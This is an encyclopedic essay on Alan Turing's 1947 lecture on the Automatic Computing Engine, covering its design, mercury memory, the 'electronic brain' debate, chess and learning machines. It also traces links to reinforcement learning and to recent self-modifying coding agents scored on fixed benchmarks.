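# Alan Turing's 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine and its forecasts of learning machines

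## The lecture, its occasion and the machine it described

On 20 February 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, an electronic computer that he had designed but nobody had yet built. He spent most of the lecture explaining how such a machine would work and turned to its effects towards the end. He expected it to end large-scale calculation by hand, take over the jobs of the people who programmed it and do more and more mathematics. He also argued that a machine able to change its own instructions might learn from experience. He gave no dates for these developments. He presented the end of hand computing as a prediction, while the learning machine was closer to a proposal for experiments.

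The lecture began at 5 p.m. at Burlington House in London, where the Royal Astronomical Society had its rooms. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the time and place in his introduction to the lecture in *The Essential Turing* (2004), citing the diary of Turing's colleague Mike Woodger. King's College, Cambridge, holds a copy of the typescript, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, on 31 sheets with additions in Turing's handwriting. A line is missing from the foot of one page and a few words are illegible, both in a technical passage on memory. The lecture was first published in 1986, thirty-nine years after Turing gave it. Andrew Hodges lists that volume and the later editions in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*.

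### An engine on paper

Turing worked at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government institution in Teddington, on the edge of London. John Womersley, the head of its new Mathematics Division, had read Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers before the war, and in 1945 he hired Turing as a one-man section to design a computer. By the end of that year Turing had finished a 48-page report, *Proposed Electronic Calculator*, with circuit diagrams, sample programs and a cost estimate of £11,200. In *Turing's Zeitgeist*, Carpenter and Doran (2014) call this estimate the start of the computer industry's long tradition of hopeless underestimates. In January 1947 a newspaper report, *Machine with a Memory*, put the price at £125,000 and the building time at two years.

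Little hardware had been built. The NPL had passed the engineering to the Post Office Research Station, where Thomas Flowers had built Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer. In March 1946 Flowers hoped to deliver a minimal ACE by August or September, but urgent telephone work left him only two engineers for the project. The design also kept changing. Turing had reached Version VII by the end of 1946, and in November the laboratory had proposed a different kind of memory, which would have wasted most of the two engineers' work. Programming went better, and Turing and his small group had been writing programs for the unbuilt machine for well over a year.

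From 1 to 20 January 1947 Turing visited several American groups that were trying to build computers of the same general type as the ACE. He reported on 3 February that he was struck by how the engineers there always worked in the same building as the mathematicians. He wanted the same arrangement for the ACE, because he found that telephone calls to the Post Office seldom cleared anything up when neither side could point to a diagram.

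Turing left for Cambridge that autumn and resigned from the NPL in May 1948. His former colleagues ran the first program on a much smaller version of the machine, the Pilot Model ACE, on 10 May 1950. More than thirty units of a commercial version, the DEUCE, were sold from 1955 onwards. Copeland and Proudfoot date the full-scale ACE to 1958 in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*.

### Digital and universal

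Turing told the mathematicians that they should care less about the machine's being electronic than about its being digital. Electronics gave it speed, and without speed he doubted that anyone would pay for it. Digital working gave it accuracy and range. An analogue machine represents a number by a physical quantity, such as the rotation of a shaft, so an extra decimal place demands finer parts; Turing reckoned that each one meant a complete redesign and perhaps ten times the cost. A digital machine represents a number by a string of digits, and doubling the length of the string takes less than twice the equipment. The best analogue machine of the day, the differential analyser, could handle most ordinary differential equations but hardly any partial ones, and could not manage large sets of simultaneous equations. The ACE, as Turing put it in the *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*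 (1947), could do any job that a human computer could do. (In 1947 a "computer" was usually a person employed to calculate.)

He based that claim on his work of 1936, in which he imagined a machine with a central mechanism and an infinite tape for memory. He concluded that machines of this type can carry out any rule-of-thumb process, now called an algorithm, which someone can follow step by step without judgement. The tape has to be infinite in the theory because a machine with finite memory has only finitely many states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and loop from then on.

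One machine of this type, the universal machine, can do the work of all the others. The user punches on its tape a description of what the machine to be imitated would do in every configuration. The universal machine looks up this description at each step and acts on it. Imitating a more complicated machine requires a more complicated description, but no change to the mechanism. Turing described computers such as the ACE as "practical versions of the universal machine", with a large finite memory in place of the tape. He gave the example of converting the ACE's binary results into decimal for its users. An engineer would ordinarily add a converter circuit, but Turing could solve the problem by "pure paper work", writing further instructions that would fill two extra units of memory.

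Scholars dispute how much the computers of the 1940s owed to Turing's 1936 paper. The historian Leo Corry, in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, argues that the link is mostly hindsight. He reads the machines of 1936 as purely mathematical objects. Turing worked on two physical calculators before the war and used the universal machine for neither, and his 1945 report on the ACE does not mention it. Copeland and Proudfoot take the opposite view, citing draft notes for the report in which Turing does compare the universal machine with the ACE. Corry uses the same notes. In them Turing explains that the tape arrangement "could not be taken over as it stood", since finding an item on a long tape takes too long. This shows that Turing had the 1936 machine in mind while he designed the ACE but did not regard it as a blueprint. The lecture shows only what he thought by 1947, and is not evidence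 that he wanted to build a computer in 1936, which is the idea Corry chiefly attacks.

### Instruction tables

Turing called a program an instruction table. Each instruction for the ACE was a "word" of 32 binary digits (0s or 1s, now called bits). A part called the control would fetch each instruction from memory, interpret it and set the circuits to carry it out.

His main example was division, for which the ACE had no circuit. To find 1/a, the machine starts from a guess u, replaces it with u + u(1 − au), and repeats this with each new value. If a is 3 and the first guess is 0.3, the error, measured by 1 − au, is 0.1. The next guess is 0.33, with an error of 0.01, and the one after that is 0.3333, with an error of 0.0001. The error squares at every step because 1 − a(u + u(1 − au)) equals (1 − au)². The method therefore converges quickly from any first guess whose error lies between −1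 and 1.

The programmer writes the instructions for one round, and the machine repeats them in a cycle. To let the machine leave the cycle, Turing used "discrimination", a choice of the next instruction that depends on a result the machine has just computed. Here it leaves when the error is small enough, much as a pilot circling an aerodrome asks after each circle for permission to land. One way to arrange this was to have the machine compute a number that is either 0 or 1 and add it to the instruction at the branch point, turning it into a different instruction. This works because instructions are stored in memory as numbers, just as data are, and Turing's later proposal for a learning machine depends on the same fact.

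Turing thought the most important idea in programming was probably the "standard subsidiary table", now called a subroutine. For example, many calculations need interpolation, the estimation of values that fall between known ones. Somebody works out the instructions for it once and can then forget the details, because any other set of instructions that needs interpolation refers to the place in memory where they are stored. Turing imagined a customer arriving with a differential equation. The staff would take most of the instructions off the shelf as ready-punched cards, punch a few new ones, put the whole pack into a card reader and press a button. He expected discipline to be a difficulty and wanted some "efficient librarian types" to keep order.

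### Storing numbers in mercury

Turing spent about a quarter of the lecture on memory. He considered it more fundamental than fast arithmetic and thought any machine would need much more of it before it could show real intelligence.

Turing first explained why the obvious ways of storing information were impractical. On a tape with three million entries, each equally likely to be needed next, the machine would have to move past a million entries on average to reach the right one. Books are better because they can be opened at any page, but moving them quickly takes enormous power. A machine that moved a 200-gram book ten metres every millisecond would have to move it at 10,000 metres a second. If the kinetic energy were wasted each time, the machine would use 10 billion watts, which Turing put at about half the country's power consumption. Using a pair of electronic valves (vacuum tubes)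 for each binary digit would give almost instant access, but storing an ordinary novel this way would have cost many millions of pounds.

Turing chose the acoustic delay line as a compromise for the ACE, and credited the idea to Presper Eckert, chief engineer of the American ENIAC computer. The delay line is a five-foot tube of mercury with a quartz crystal at each end. An electrical pulse makes the first crystal send a compression wave down the tube; a pulse stands for 1 and a gap for 0. Sound travels through mercury at about one and a half kilometres a second, so a wave takes just over a millisecond to reach the other end. With digits one microsecond apart, the tube holds 1,024 at once. The far crystal turns each wave back into a voltage, and a circuit feeds the pulses in again at the start, which preserves the information for as long as they keep circulating.

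A plain amplifier could not keep the stored pulses intact, because every trip distorts them a little and the distortions would build up within about ten trips. Turing's circuit instead used each arriving pulse to let through a fresh one from the machine's clock. He stated the requirement in terms of topology. Every possible signal is a point in a space, and each message the store must hold has its own region of that space. Each region is then enlarged on all sides by the size of the largest random disturbance. The store works if no two enlarged regions overlap, so that noise cannot turn one message into another, and if one trip round the circuit brings any signal in an enlarged region back inside the original one.

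Turing added a small theorem on why the clock is necessary. Suppose each message has an ideal signal that the circuit reproduces exactly, and any two different ideal signals differ by at least some minimum amount. Without a clock, the circuit works the same way at every moment, so an ideal signal shifted slightly in time must also be ideal. A small enough shift changes the signal by less than the minimum, so the shifted signal must be the same as the original. Repeating the argument shows that the signal is constant and therefore cannot carry a pattern of pulses.

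The ACE was to have 200 of these tubes, each storing 1,024 binary digits, for a total of 204,800 digits, or 25 kilobytes. Turing rounded this to "about 200,000" and judged it "probably comparable with the memory capacity of a minnow". Filled entirely with instructions, the memory would hold 6,400 of them. If the machine obeyed each one only once, even at the slowest possible rate, it would finish in sixteen seconds, which is why Turing thought cycles of repeated instructions so important. The wait for an item averaged half a millisecond, but a programmer could cut it to an effective 150 microseconds, chiefly by placing each instruction where it would emerge from the mercury just when the machine needed it.

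Turing expected mercury delay lines to be replaced. Their chief advantage, he said, was that they were "already a going concern". He called a rival method "probably the ultimate solution". It stored digits as patches of electric charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube, the kind then used in television sets. For a few years his forecast seemed right. The Manchester computer that ran the world's first stored program in June 1948 used such tubes, and so did the influential machine that John von Neumann's group had running in Princeton by 1951. But the forecast failed. From the mid-1950s, computer makers turned to magnetic cores, tiny rings that hold a digit by the direction of their magnetism, and in the 1970s they switched to semiconductor chips. His more general point, that a store must keep renewing what it holds, still applies to the main memory of present-day computers, which holds bits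 as electric charges that leak away, so the circuits rewrite them many times a second.

### The quarrel over "electronic brains"

When Turing spoke, the British press had been arguing about computers for nearly four months. On 31 October 1946 Admiral Lord Mountbatten, a wireless specialist and the new president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers, told its anniversary dinner at the Savoy Hotel that an "electronic brain" was coming. Newspapers adopted the phrase. The Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946) reported the speech at length, and the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, covered it on 4 November in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946).

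Douglas Hartree, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in a letter to the Times on 7 November that these machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", as quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). The Daily Telegraph published interviews with both Hartree and Turing the same day. According to Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, Hartree told the reporter that the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator, and that the fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". Turing told the paper that people would one day, perhaps in thirty years, ask the machine questions as easily as they asked each other, though he gave no dated forecast of this kind in the lecture.

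Hartree supported the machine. He had built a differential analyser out of Meccano in the 1930s and had backed Turing's ACE proposal before the NPL's committee in March 1946. Physics Today's *Douglas Hartree* presents him as an enthusiast, who called the implications of the ACE "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". But he objected to the word "brain" because it would lead the public to believe that the equipment could think for itself, when in fact the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. In a 1949 book he supported this with a remark by Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. He also conceded that somebody might yet build equipment that could learn, and called the question "stimulating and exciting", but he denied that any machine then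 built or planned had this ability.

Hartree's real disagreement with Turing was over this last point. He wrote as though a learning machine would be a new kind of equipment, whereas Turing thought the ACE was already enough, since a universal machine can imitate any other if it has the right instructions. Turing had told the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, probably in 1946, that the ACE would at first work in a wholly disciplined way and without originality, but that "there is nothing in its construction which obliges us" to use it that way. In the lecture he granted that the machines had so far done only what people told them to do, and asked whether that had to continue.

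Gonçalves reads this passage as a reply to Hartree, and Hartree's 1949 concession as a reply to Turing. The first reading is plausible because the passage's wording closely matches the letter to the Times, although Turing named nobody ("It has been said that..."). The second is harder to establish because the lecture was not in print, but Hartree did have the opportunity to hear about it. The *Archive catalogue* of Turing documents for 1947 includes notes dated 6 March, two weeks after the lecture, on a visit Hartree made to discuss progress on the ACE.

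Mountbatten's speech also bears on a claim of priority. Copeland writes that Turing's lecture was, so far as is known, "the earliest public lecture to mention computer intelligence", and in their timeline he and Proudfoot repeat this without the qualification. Yet Mountbatten had spoken sixteen weeks earlier, and the British Institution of Radio Engineers (1946) printed his address in its journal that December. The electronic brain, he said, would provide "an intelligent—I repeat, intelligent—link" between information about machinery and the action needed to control it. Designers were at work on machines that would exercise choice and judgment, and one of them could even play "a rather mediocre game of chess". (Turing's own report of 1945 had said that a computer could fairly easily play "a rather bad game", and the remark may have reached Mountbatten from there at some remove.)

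Mountbatten's speech, given at a dinner for some 450 members and guests, was arguably not a public lecture, but it was much more public than Turing's talk to a mathematical society, because part of it was broadcast overseas and newspapers reported it within days. Copeland's claim therefore does not hold up as he words it. A narrower claim does, at least against Mountbatten's speech, because Turing gave an account of how a machine could come to do something its programmers had not foreseen and Mountbatten did not. Mountbatten compared his electronic brain to the part of the human brain that controls breathing and balance, and described it as always acting under general directions from people.

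## A machine that learns by altering its own instructions

Turing began his case for the learning machine by granting most of the objection that computers could only do what they were told. He agreed that a machine that did anything else had made a mistake, and that its builders meant at first to treat it as a slave, giving it only jobs that somebody had thought out in detail. He then asked whether they always had to use it that way.

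Turing explained that an instruction table sits in the same memory as the numbers it works on, so some of its instructions can change others. If the table changes itself whenever "good reason" arises, and the machine runs for long enough, the instructions may end up altered "out of all recognition" while the machine still does worthwhile calculations, perhaps the original ones but much more efficiently. The people who put in the first instructions would not have foreseen this progress. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who learns much from a teacher and then adds more through his own work, and he felt that one would be "obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence".

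On this account the machine still follows its instructions at every step, but the people who wrote them need not know everything that will result. Turing was right about this, and it is also true of programs that don't modify themselves. A program that searches for large prime numbers, for example, finds answers its author did not know. A program that modifies itself can produce a new method as well as a new result.

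It is less clear that unforeseen improvement is enough for intelligence. Natural selection produces it, and few people would call natural selection intelligent. In his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described evolution as a search for combinations of genes that survive, and he took its success as some support for the idea that thinking consists mainly of search. Someone who finds that comparison absurd will want a further condition, perhaps that the machine at least partly understands the purpose of its changes. The lecture does not argue against such a condition.

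The report also weakens the word "obliged". Turing wrote there that we are seldom tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little plan behind it. One person might call a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not. If so, whether an improvement is unforeseen depends partly on the observer, and someone who learned more about the machine could stop calling it intelligent even though the machine had not changed.

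Turing's comparison of the machine with a pupil works better as an argument about credit. He wrote in 1948 that a teacher is pleased when a pupil makes discoveries but doesn't claim them unless he taught them to the pupil. In a 1953 essay on chess, he imagined a Defence Minister who orders research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and asked whether the minister or the inventor of the shield should get the credit.

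### A planned change to an instruction

The lecture's division routine is a worked example of a machine changing its own instructions, but the machine learns nothing by it. The routine improves a guess at 1/a until the error is small enough. Turing suggested stopping when the error fell below 2⁻³¹, or about 0.0000000005, roughly the finest difference that a 32-digit word can record. With a = 3 and a first guess of 0.3, the error in exact arithmetic is 0.00000001 after three rounds and falls below the limit on the fourth.

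Until the machine is due to exit the loop, it adds 0 to the instruction at the fork in every round, which leaves the instruction unchanged. Then it adds 1, which produces a different instruction that takes the machine out of the loop.

The programmer chose this change, the condition for it and its effect. Starting from the same first guess, the machine will need as many rounds to compute its thousandth reciprocal as its first. To learn, it would have to try changes that nobody had specified and have a rule for deciding which to keep, because most random changes to a working program break it. Turing told the mathematicians, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience", and added that letting it alter its own instructions provides the mechanism but "does not get us very far".

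Turing had already suggested a kind of rule in his letter to Ross Ashby. He wrote that the ACE could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them", and that he had been hoping to make it do this. He advised Ashby to experiment on the ACE instead of building a special machine. He thought the brain might well learn by growing new connections between its nerve cells, but a model inside the ACE could allow for that by changing only the "remembered data, describing the mode of behaviour", and not the ACE itself. He did not say in the letter how the machine would judge a variation.

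### Training by pleasure and pain

Turing spent the academic year 1947–48 on leave in Cambridge. Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the NPL, explained that Turing wanted to find out whether a machine could learn by experience. Darwin dismissed the resulting paper, *Intelligent Machinery*, as a schoolboy's essay, and it remained unpublished until 1968.

The report starts from what Turing called "unorganised machines", whose parts are connected largely at random. In the simplest kind, each unit takes a 0 or a 1 from each of two randomly chosen units and outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Turing suggested that a newborn's cortex is an unorganised machine and that education organises it.

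He gave his most detailed account of learning for a different design, the P-type machine. It has a fixed number of situations and a table of what to do in each, with many entries undecided. When the machine reaches an undecided entry, it picks 0 or 1 at random and enters the choice tentatively. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancels all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them all permanent. Turing worked these machines by hand, with tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink. One example with five situations soon got stuck alternating between actions B and A, until a pain signal broke the cycle.

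By 1948 Turing had a definite but crude rule for which changes to keep. A pleasure signal made every tentative entry permanent, including any that had nothing to do with the success.

Turing trained a larger P-type machine, with extra memory attached, into a universal machine, but he found his technique "perhaps a little disappointing". He first ran the machine under continuous pain and watched it for some thousands of steps, until he could reconstruct its table. He then worked out what the undecided entries ought to be, and used pleasure and pain to push the machine towards those values. Because the teacher knew the whole answer in advance, the result does not meet the lecture's test of unforeseen progress.

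Turing had hoped that a machine taught to add and later to multiply would reuse its old adding routine as part of the new one. Experiments on that scale were too laborious to do by hand, and he planned to continue once electronic computers were running. Copeland writes in his introduction to the report that Turing seems never to have simulated neural networks on the Manchester computer when he had the chance.

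### How much memory a learner needs

In the lecture, Turing estimated the human brain's memory at about ten billion binary digits, or 1.25 gigabytes. He thought the brain used most of this for visual impressions and in other wasteful ways, so an experimenter who kept to a narrow field such as chess might make real progress with a few million digits. Three million digits would be under 400 kilobytes, about fifteen times the memory he planned for the ACE.

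Turing's estimate of the memory needed for a narrow field was good. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that improved by playing against itself. He ran it on an IBM 704, whose fast memory held at most about 1.2 million binary digits, although he also stored positions on tape. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, wrote TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from games against itself and reached the level of strong human players. One version had 198 inputs and 80 internal units, and so about 16,000 adjustable numbers, which take up about half a million binary digits at 32 digits each.

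General-purpose language models are far larger. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion adjustable numbers that anyone can download. At the common size of 16 binary digits each, these numbers take up 560 billion binary digits, 56 times Turing's figure for a whole brain.

His figure for the brain is harder to check, because nobody knows how much a brain stores in each connection between nerve cells. But neuroscientists commonly estimate that the brain has about a hundred trillion connections. Even at one binary digit each, it would hold ten thousand times as much as Turing supposed.

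### Chess

Turing told the mathematicians that it would probably be quite easy to write instruction tables that would let the ACE beat an average chess player. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had told him of winning games by rule of thumb, although Turing noted that he did not know how good Shannon's opponents were.

In 1948 Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised a set of rules for choosing chess moves, later known as Turochamp, and worked through it by hand. It beat Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner. Turing published similar rules in 1953. The player considers every possible move and every reply, follows captures further, and compares the two sides' pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. A second score, for factors such as mobility and castling, breaks ties.

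Turing's typescript of the essay included a game that these rules lost to a weak player, by checkmate on move 29. They had no defence against forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and he annotated one of the late moves "Fiddling while Rome burns". He described the system as a caricature of his own play. Judging by this game, the ACE would have beaten beginners, but Turing was too hopeful in thinking it "quite easy" to make it beat an average player. He began to code Turochamp for the Ferranti computer at Manchester but never finished. In 1951 Dietrich Prinz wrote the first chess program to run on a computer, for the same machine. It could only solve problems with a checkmate in two moves, and it took longer than a person would.

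Turing gave no date for his chess forecast, which later computers fulfilled by playing far better than the average player. On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It had 256 processors and examined 200 million possible moves a second. Copeland attributes the progress since Turing's day much more to faster hardware than to advances in artificial intelligence. Turing said in the lecture that he would not find a victory by fixed rules very significant, and Deep Blue won chiefly by searching through possible moves.

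AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, comes much closer to what Turing wanted. It started from the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself until it was stronger than any human. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that people had designed its learning procedure, which stayed fixed throughout. AlphaZero also trained without human opponents. Turing thought a machine needed contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards, and he recommended chess partly because the opponent's moves would provide that contact.

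### Learning from reward

AlphaZero is a product of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and comes to prefer the actions that earn rewards. On 5 March 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery announced that Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton had won the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025). Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google, which sponsors the prize, quoted Turing's line about a machine that can learn from experience and said that reinforcement learning "directly answers Turing's challenge". Sutton also quoted the line in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with both winners in Communications of the ACM, and said it had turned out to be the key to the subject.

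Barto and Sutton's best-known method, temporal difference learning, addresses the fault in Turing's pleasure signal. When a reward comes long after the actions that led to it, the learner has to work out which actions deserve credit. With this method, the program predicts at every step how much reward is still to come. If the prediction rises from one step to the next, the program treats the rise as a reward and adjusts without waiting for the end of the game. TD-Gammon is named after this method.

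Dean's claim goes too far as a reading of the 1947 lecture. Turing did not mention reward in the lecture, and in his next sentence he named the mechanism he had in mind, the machine's power to alter its own instructions. Shortly afterwards he compared a mathematician's training to putting instruction tables into a machine. Sutton, by contrast, defines reinforcement learning as learning without instruction, in which the learner finds out how well it did but never what it should have done.

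Turing's letter to Ashby and his 1948 report are better evidence for the connection, since he refers to trial and error in the letter and to pleasure and pain in the report. Even in 1948, though, he treated reward as one part of teaching, and gave the P-type machine separate input lines on which the teacher could communicate "unemotionally". ACM traces the idea to his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, rather than to the lecture.

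Sutton also used the idea of experience to criticise language models. He told Communications of the ACM that they learn from what humans have written and have no goals of their own, and that deep learning in general "has to learn and then be frozen". Turing would have had reason to share the complaint about freezing, because he imagined a machine that kept altering itself while it worked. But he thought learning from people was essential.

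### Changing numbers and changing code

A neural network, the kind of system behind both AlphaZero and language models, learns through changes to its many stored numbers rather than to its program. These numbers, called weights or parameters, set how strongly each unit affects others. During training, a fixed program measures how far the network's output is from what the trainers want and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

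*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), separates learning from self-improvement. Samuel's draughts program and the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s, changed their behaviour in response to feedback, but their learning algorithms were fixed. The survey therefore classes them as advanced learning systems, not self-improving ones.

In 1948 Turing called it "really a nonsensical form of phraseology" to speak of a machine changing its own instructions, although he found it convenient. In his terms a machine is a fixed rule that leads from each state to the next, so it cannot change. We can say that a machine modifies itself only once somebody has decided which part of its memory to count as the instructions. This was easy on the ACE, since instruction tables would fill large parts of the store. In a neural network the weights are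 a good candidate, because they determine most of what the network does, nobody wrote them, and they fit Turing's phrase to Ashby about remembered data that describe a mode of behaviour.

On that reading, neural networks match most of his description. But in the lecture, the tables that make the changes can themselves be changed, while a neural network's training program normally can't be.

Other researchers who have tried to build systems that rewrite their own code have faced the same question of which changes to keep. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues report that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and weed out unproductive changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for *Goedel Machines*, first published in 2003, instead lets a machine rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that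 the rewrite is beneficial, and such proofs are almost never available in practice.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent reads the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it. The system then scores the new version on a set of tasks. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

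The system kept every version that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Any of these versions could become the parent of a new one, though better scorers were more likely to be chosen. The path to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents but led to better ones. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, progress suffered, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

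This is close to what Turing described in 1947: a program that alters its own instructions and ends up doing its original job better, in ways its programmers did not plan. But people had fixed the tests, the method of choosing parents and the form of the request for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, the team let the agent also edit the part of itself that proposes changes. Agents added a lasting memory and a record of their own performance without being told to. On a test of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the score rose from 0 to 0.71, although the first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers froze the part that proposes changes, the agents made little or no progress. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

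The highest scores came in August 2026. Liu and colleagues let an agent compare its failures across several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage, before it rewrote itself. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the underlying model, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same rewritten code scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In all three projects the agents rewrote only the code around a language model, not the model's weights, so most of their ability still came from training they could not change. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves the next step, letting an agent rewrite the script that trains its own model, to future work.

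## Human computers, programmers and the machines that would replace them

Turing's forecasts about work assumed only a fast machine that followed instructions, and he made them just before discussing machines that learn. He told the mathematicians that the ACE would do the work of about 10,000 human computers, so he expected large-scale hand computing to die out. People would still substitute values into formulae, but machines would do calculations that would take one person days.

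Turing did not explain the figure of 10,000, but it fits the ACE's planned speed. The machine was to take a little over two milliseconds to multiply two numbers of 32 binary digits, or nine to ten decimal digits. Ten thousand times as long is a little over twenty seconds, a reasonable time for a person to do the same on a desk machine. Turing added that human computers spend as long writing numbers down and deciding what to do next as they do multiplying, as would the ACE, so the ratio should roughly hold for a whole job. The Pilot Model came close to the planned speed. Copeland gives its multiplication time as three milliseconds, for numbers that carried their own scale factor. The American ENIAC, unveiled a year before Turing spoke, could compute the path of a shell in about 30 seconds, about 2,400 times as fast as a person with a desk calculator, who took some 20 hours.

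Large-scale hand computing died out within about fifteen years. The American aeronautics agency NACA had employed women as computers at its Langley laboratory in Virginia since 1935, and closed its segregated West Area Computing unit in 1958. By 1962 an electronic computer did the calculations for John Glenn's orbit of the Earth, and before the flight he asked Katherine Johnson, who had worked in that unit, to check its figures on a desk machine. Some of the human computers became programmers, including the six women who first programmed the ENIAC.

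Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, writes that Turing was the only computer pioneer to foresee this replacement of human computers, most of whom were women. Even Gonçalves's own account makes this doubtful, because he also reports Hartree's assurance that the machines would automate labour but not thought. Turing did predict the end of hand computing plainly, but in a single sentence, and he didn't discuss what would happen to the human computers.

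Turing also thought that not every user would need their own machine. They could control a distant one by telephone line, using equipment that would cost a few hundred pounds at most. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories had already demonstrated this in September 1940, when he set up a teleprinter at a mathematicians' meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and members of the audience used it to send problems to a calculator in New York. Remote use became common in the 1960s with time-sharing, in which one computer switches rapidly between many users. Personal computers reversed the trend for a while, since they eventually cost less than the terminal Turing had in mind. People now use the largest language models much as he described, from a cheap device connected to a distant machine.

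### Keeping track of errors

Turing expected the ACE to create work as well as remove it. The machine would mostly run problems too large for anyone to have tried by hand, and he thought preparing them would take "a great number of mathematicians of ability".

Some of these mathematicians would have to work out how far to trust the answers. A machine that keeps 32 binary digits rounds off almost every result, and the small errors can build up over millions of steps. The ACE would lack the common sense that lets a human computer notice when a figure looks wrong. Turing therefore wanted the error bounded by proved inequalities, and suggested that the machine could work out some of these bounds as it went along. He also considered repeating a job several times with the rounding controlled by "some electronic roulette wheel", to see how much the answers varied. He said this would waste machine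 time and give no hint of what to do if the errors were intolerable.

A proved limit on rounding error can be correct but too high to be useful. In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling estimated that solving n simultaneous equations by elimination, the method taught in schools, might multiply rounding errors by 4ⁿ⁻¹. For 18 equations that is about 17 billion, enough to destroy ten decimal digits. James Wilkinson, Turing's assistant at the NPL, recalled in his 1970 Turing Award lecture that a problem with 18 equations reached the laboratory soon after he joined in 1946. He, Turing and two colleagues solved it on desk machines. Turing expected the method to fail, but the answer was very accurate.

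Turing addressed the puzzle in *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948), where he introduced the term "condition number" for a measure of how sensitive a set of equations is to small changes. In its modern form, a condition number of 1,000 means that an error of one part in a million in the right-hand sides can cause an error of at most one part in a thousand in the solution. Wilkinson later developed backward error analysis, which identifies the slightly different problem that the computed answer solves exactly. If that problem differs from the original by less than the uncertainty in the data, the answer is as good as the data justify.

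Turing was right that computers would need this kind of mathematics, and programmers have also used his other two suggestions, running error limits and random rounding. But most later programmers never needed to prove an inequality. In his 1945 report, Turing had decided against using the machine to count the butchers due to leave the army, because reading the cards would take too long. Record-keeping of this sort became one of the main uses of computers and employed far more programmers than numerical analysis did.

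### How the masters become replaceable

Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters and servants. The masters would write its instruction tables, "thinking up deeper and deeper ways of using it". The servants would feed it cards, repair it and collect its data. He expected the machine to eventually take over the work of both groups. Mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. A device that followed a curve, for example, could do the job of the "girls" who read values off graphs and punched them on cards.

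His argument about the masters has three premises:

1. Techniques for using the machine tend to become stereotyped.
2. Anyone who understands a stereotyped technique can write it down as an instruction table.
3. The machine can carry out any instruction table.

Turing argued in the lecture that the machine could take over each technique once it had become stereotyped. He had made the same point more cheerfully in his 1945 report, writing that programming need never become drudgery because programmers could hand the mechanical parts to the machine.

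Turing's 1936 work supports the third premise, provided the machine has enough memory and time. The second premise is weaker. *OK COMPUTER* (Schaffer, 2007) describes a photograph Turing owned of a horse race finish in which the result depended on whether six inches of saliva counted as part of a horse's head. The rules did not cover this, so the decision went back to the stewards. Turing showed the picture to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned social theorist at Manchester, who used it in 1951 lectures on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to spell it out. The case does not refute Turing, because such a strange decision is hardly stereotyped, but some thoroughly routine skills are tacit too. For example, most people can read a handwritten 7 but cannot say exactly what makes it a 7.

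Machines that learn from examples avoid this difficulty. By the late 1990s neural networks were reading the amounts on millions of bank cheques, although nobody had written down a full set of rules for recognising the digits. A machine can now take over a technique if it has enough examples of people using it well, or some way to score its own attempts. The masters are therefore easier to replace than Turing's argument implies. Turing could have drawn this conclusion himself, since he proposed a learning machine a few minutes later in the lecture.

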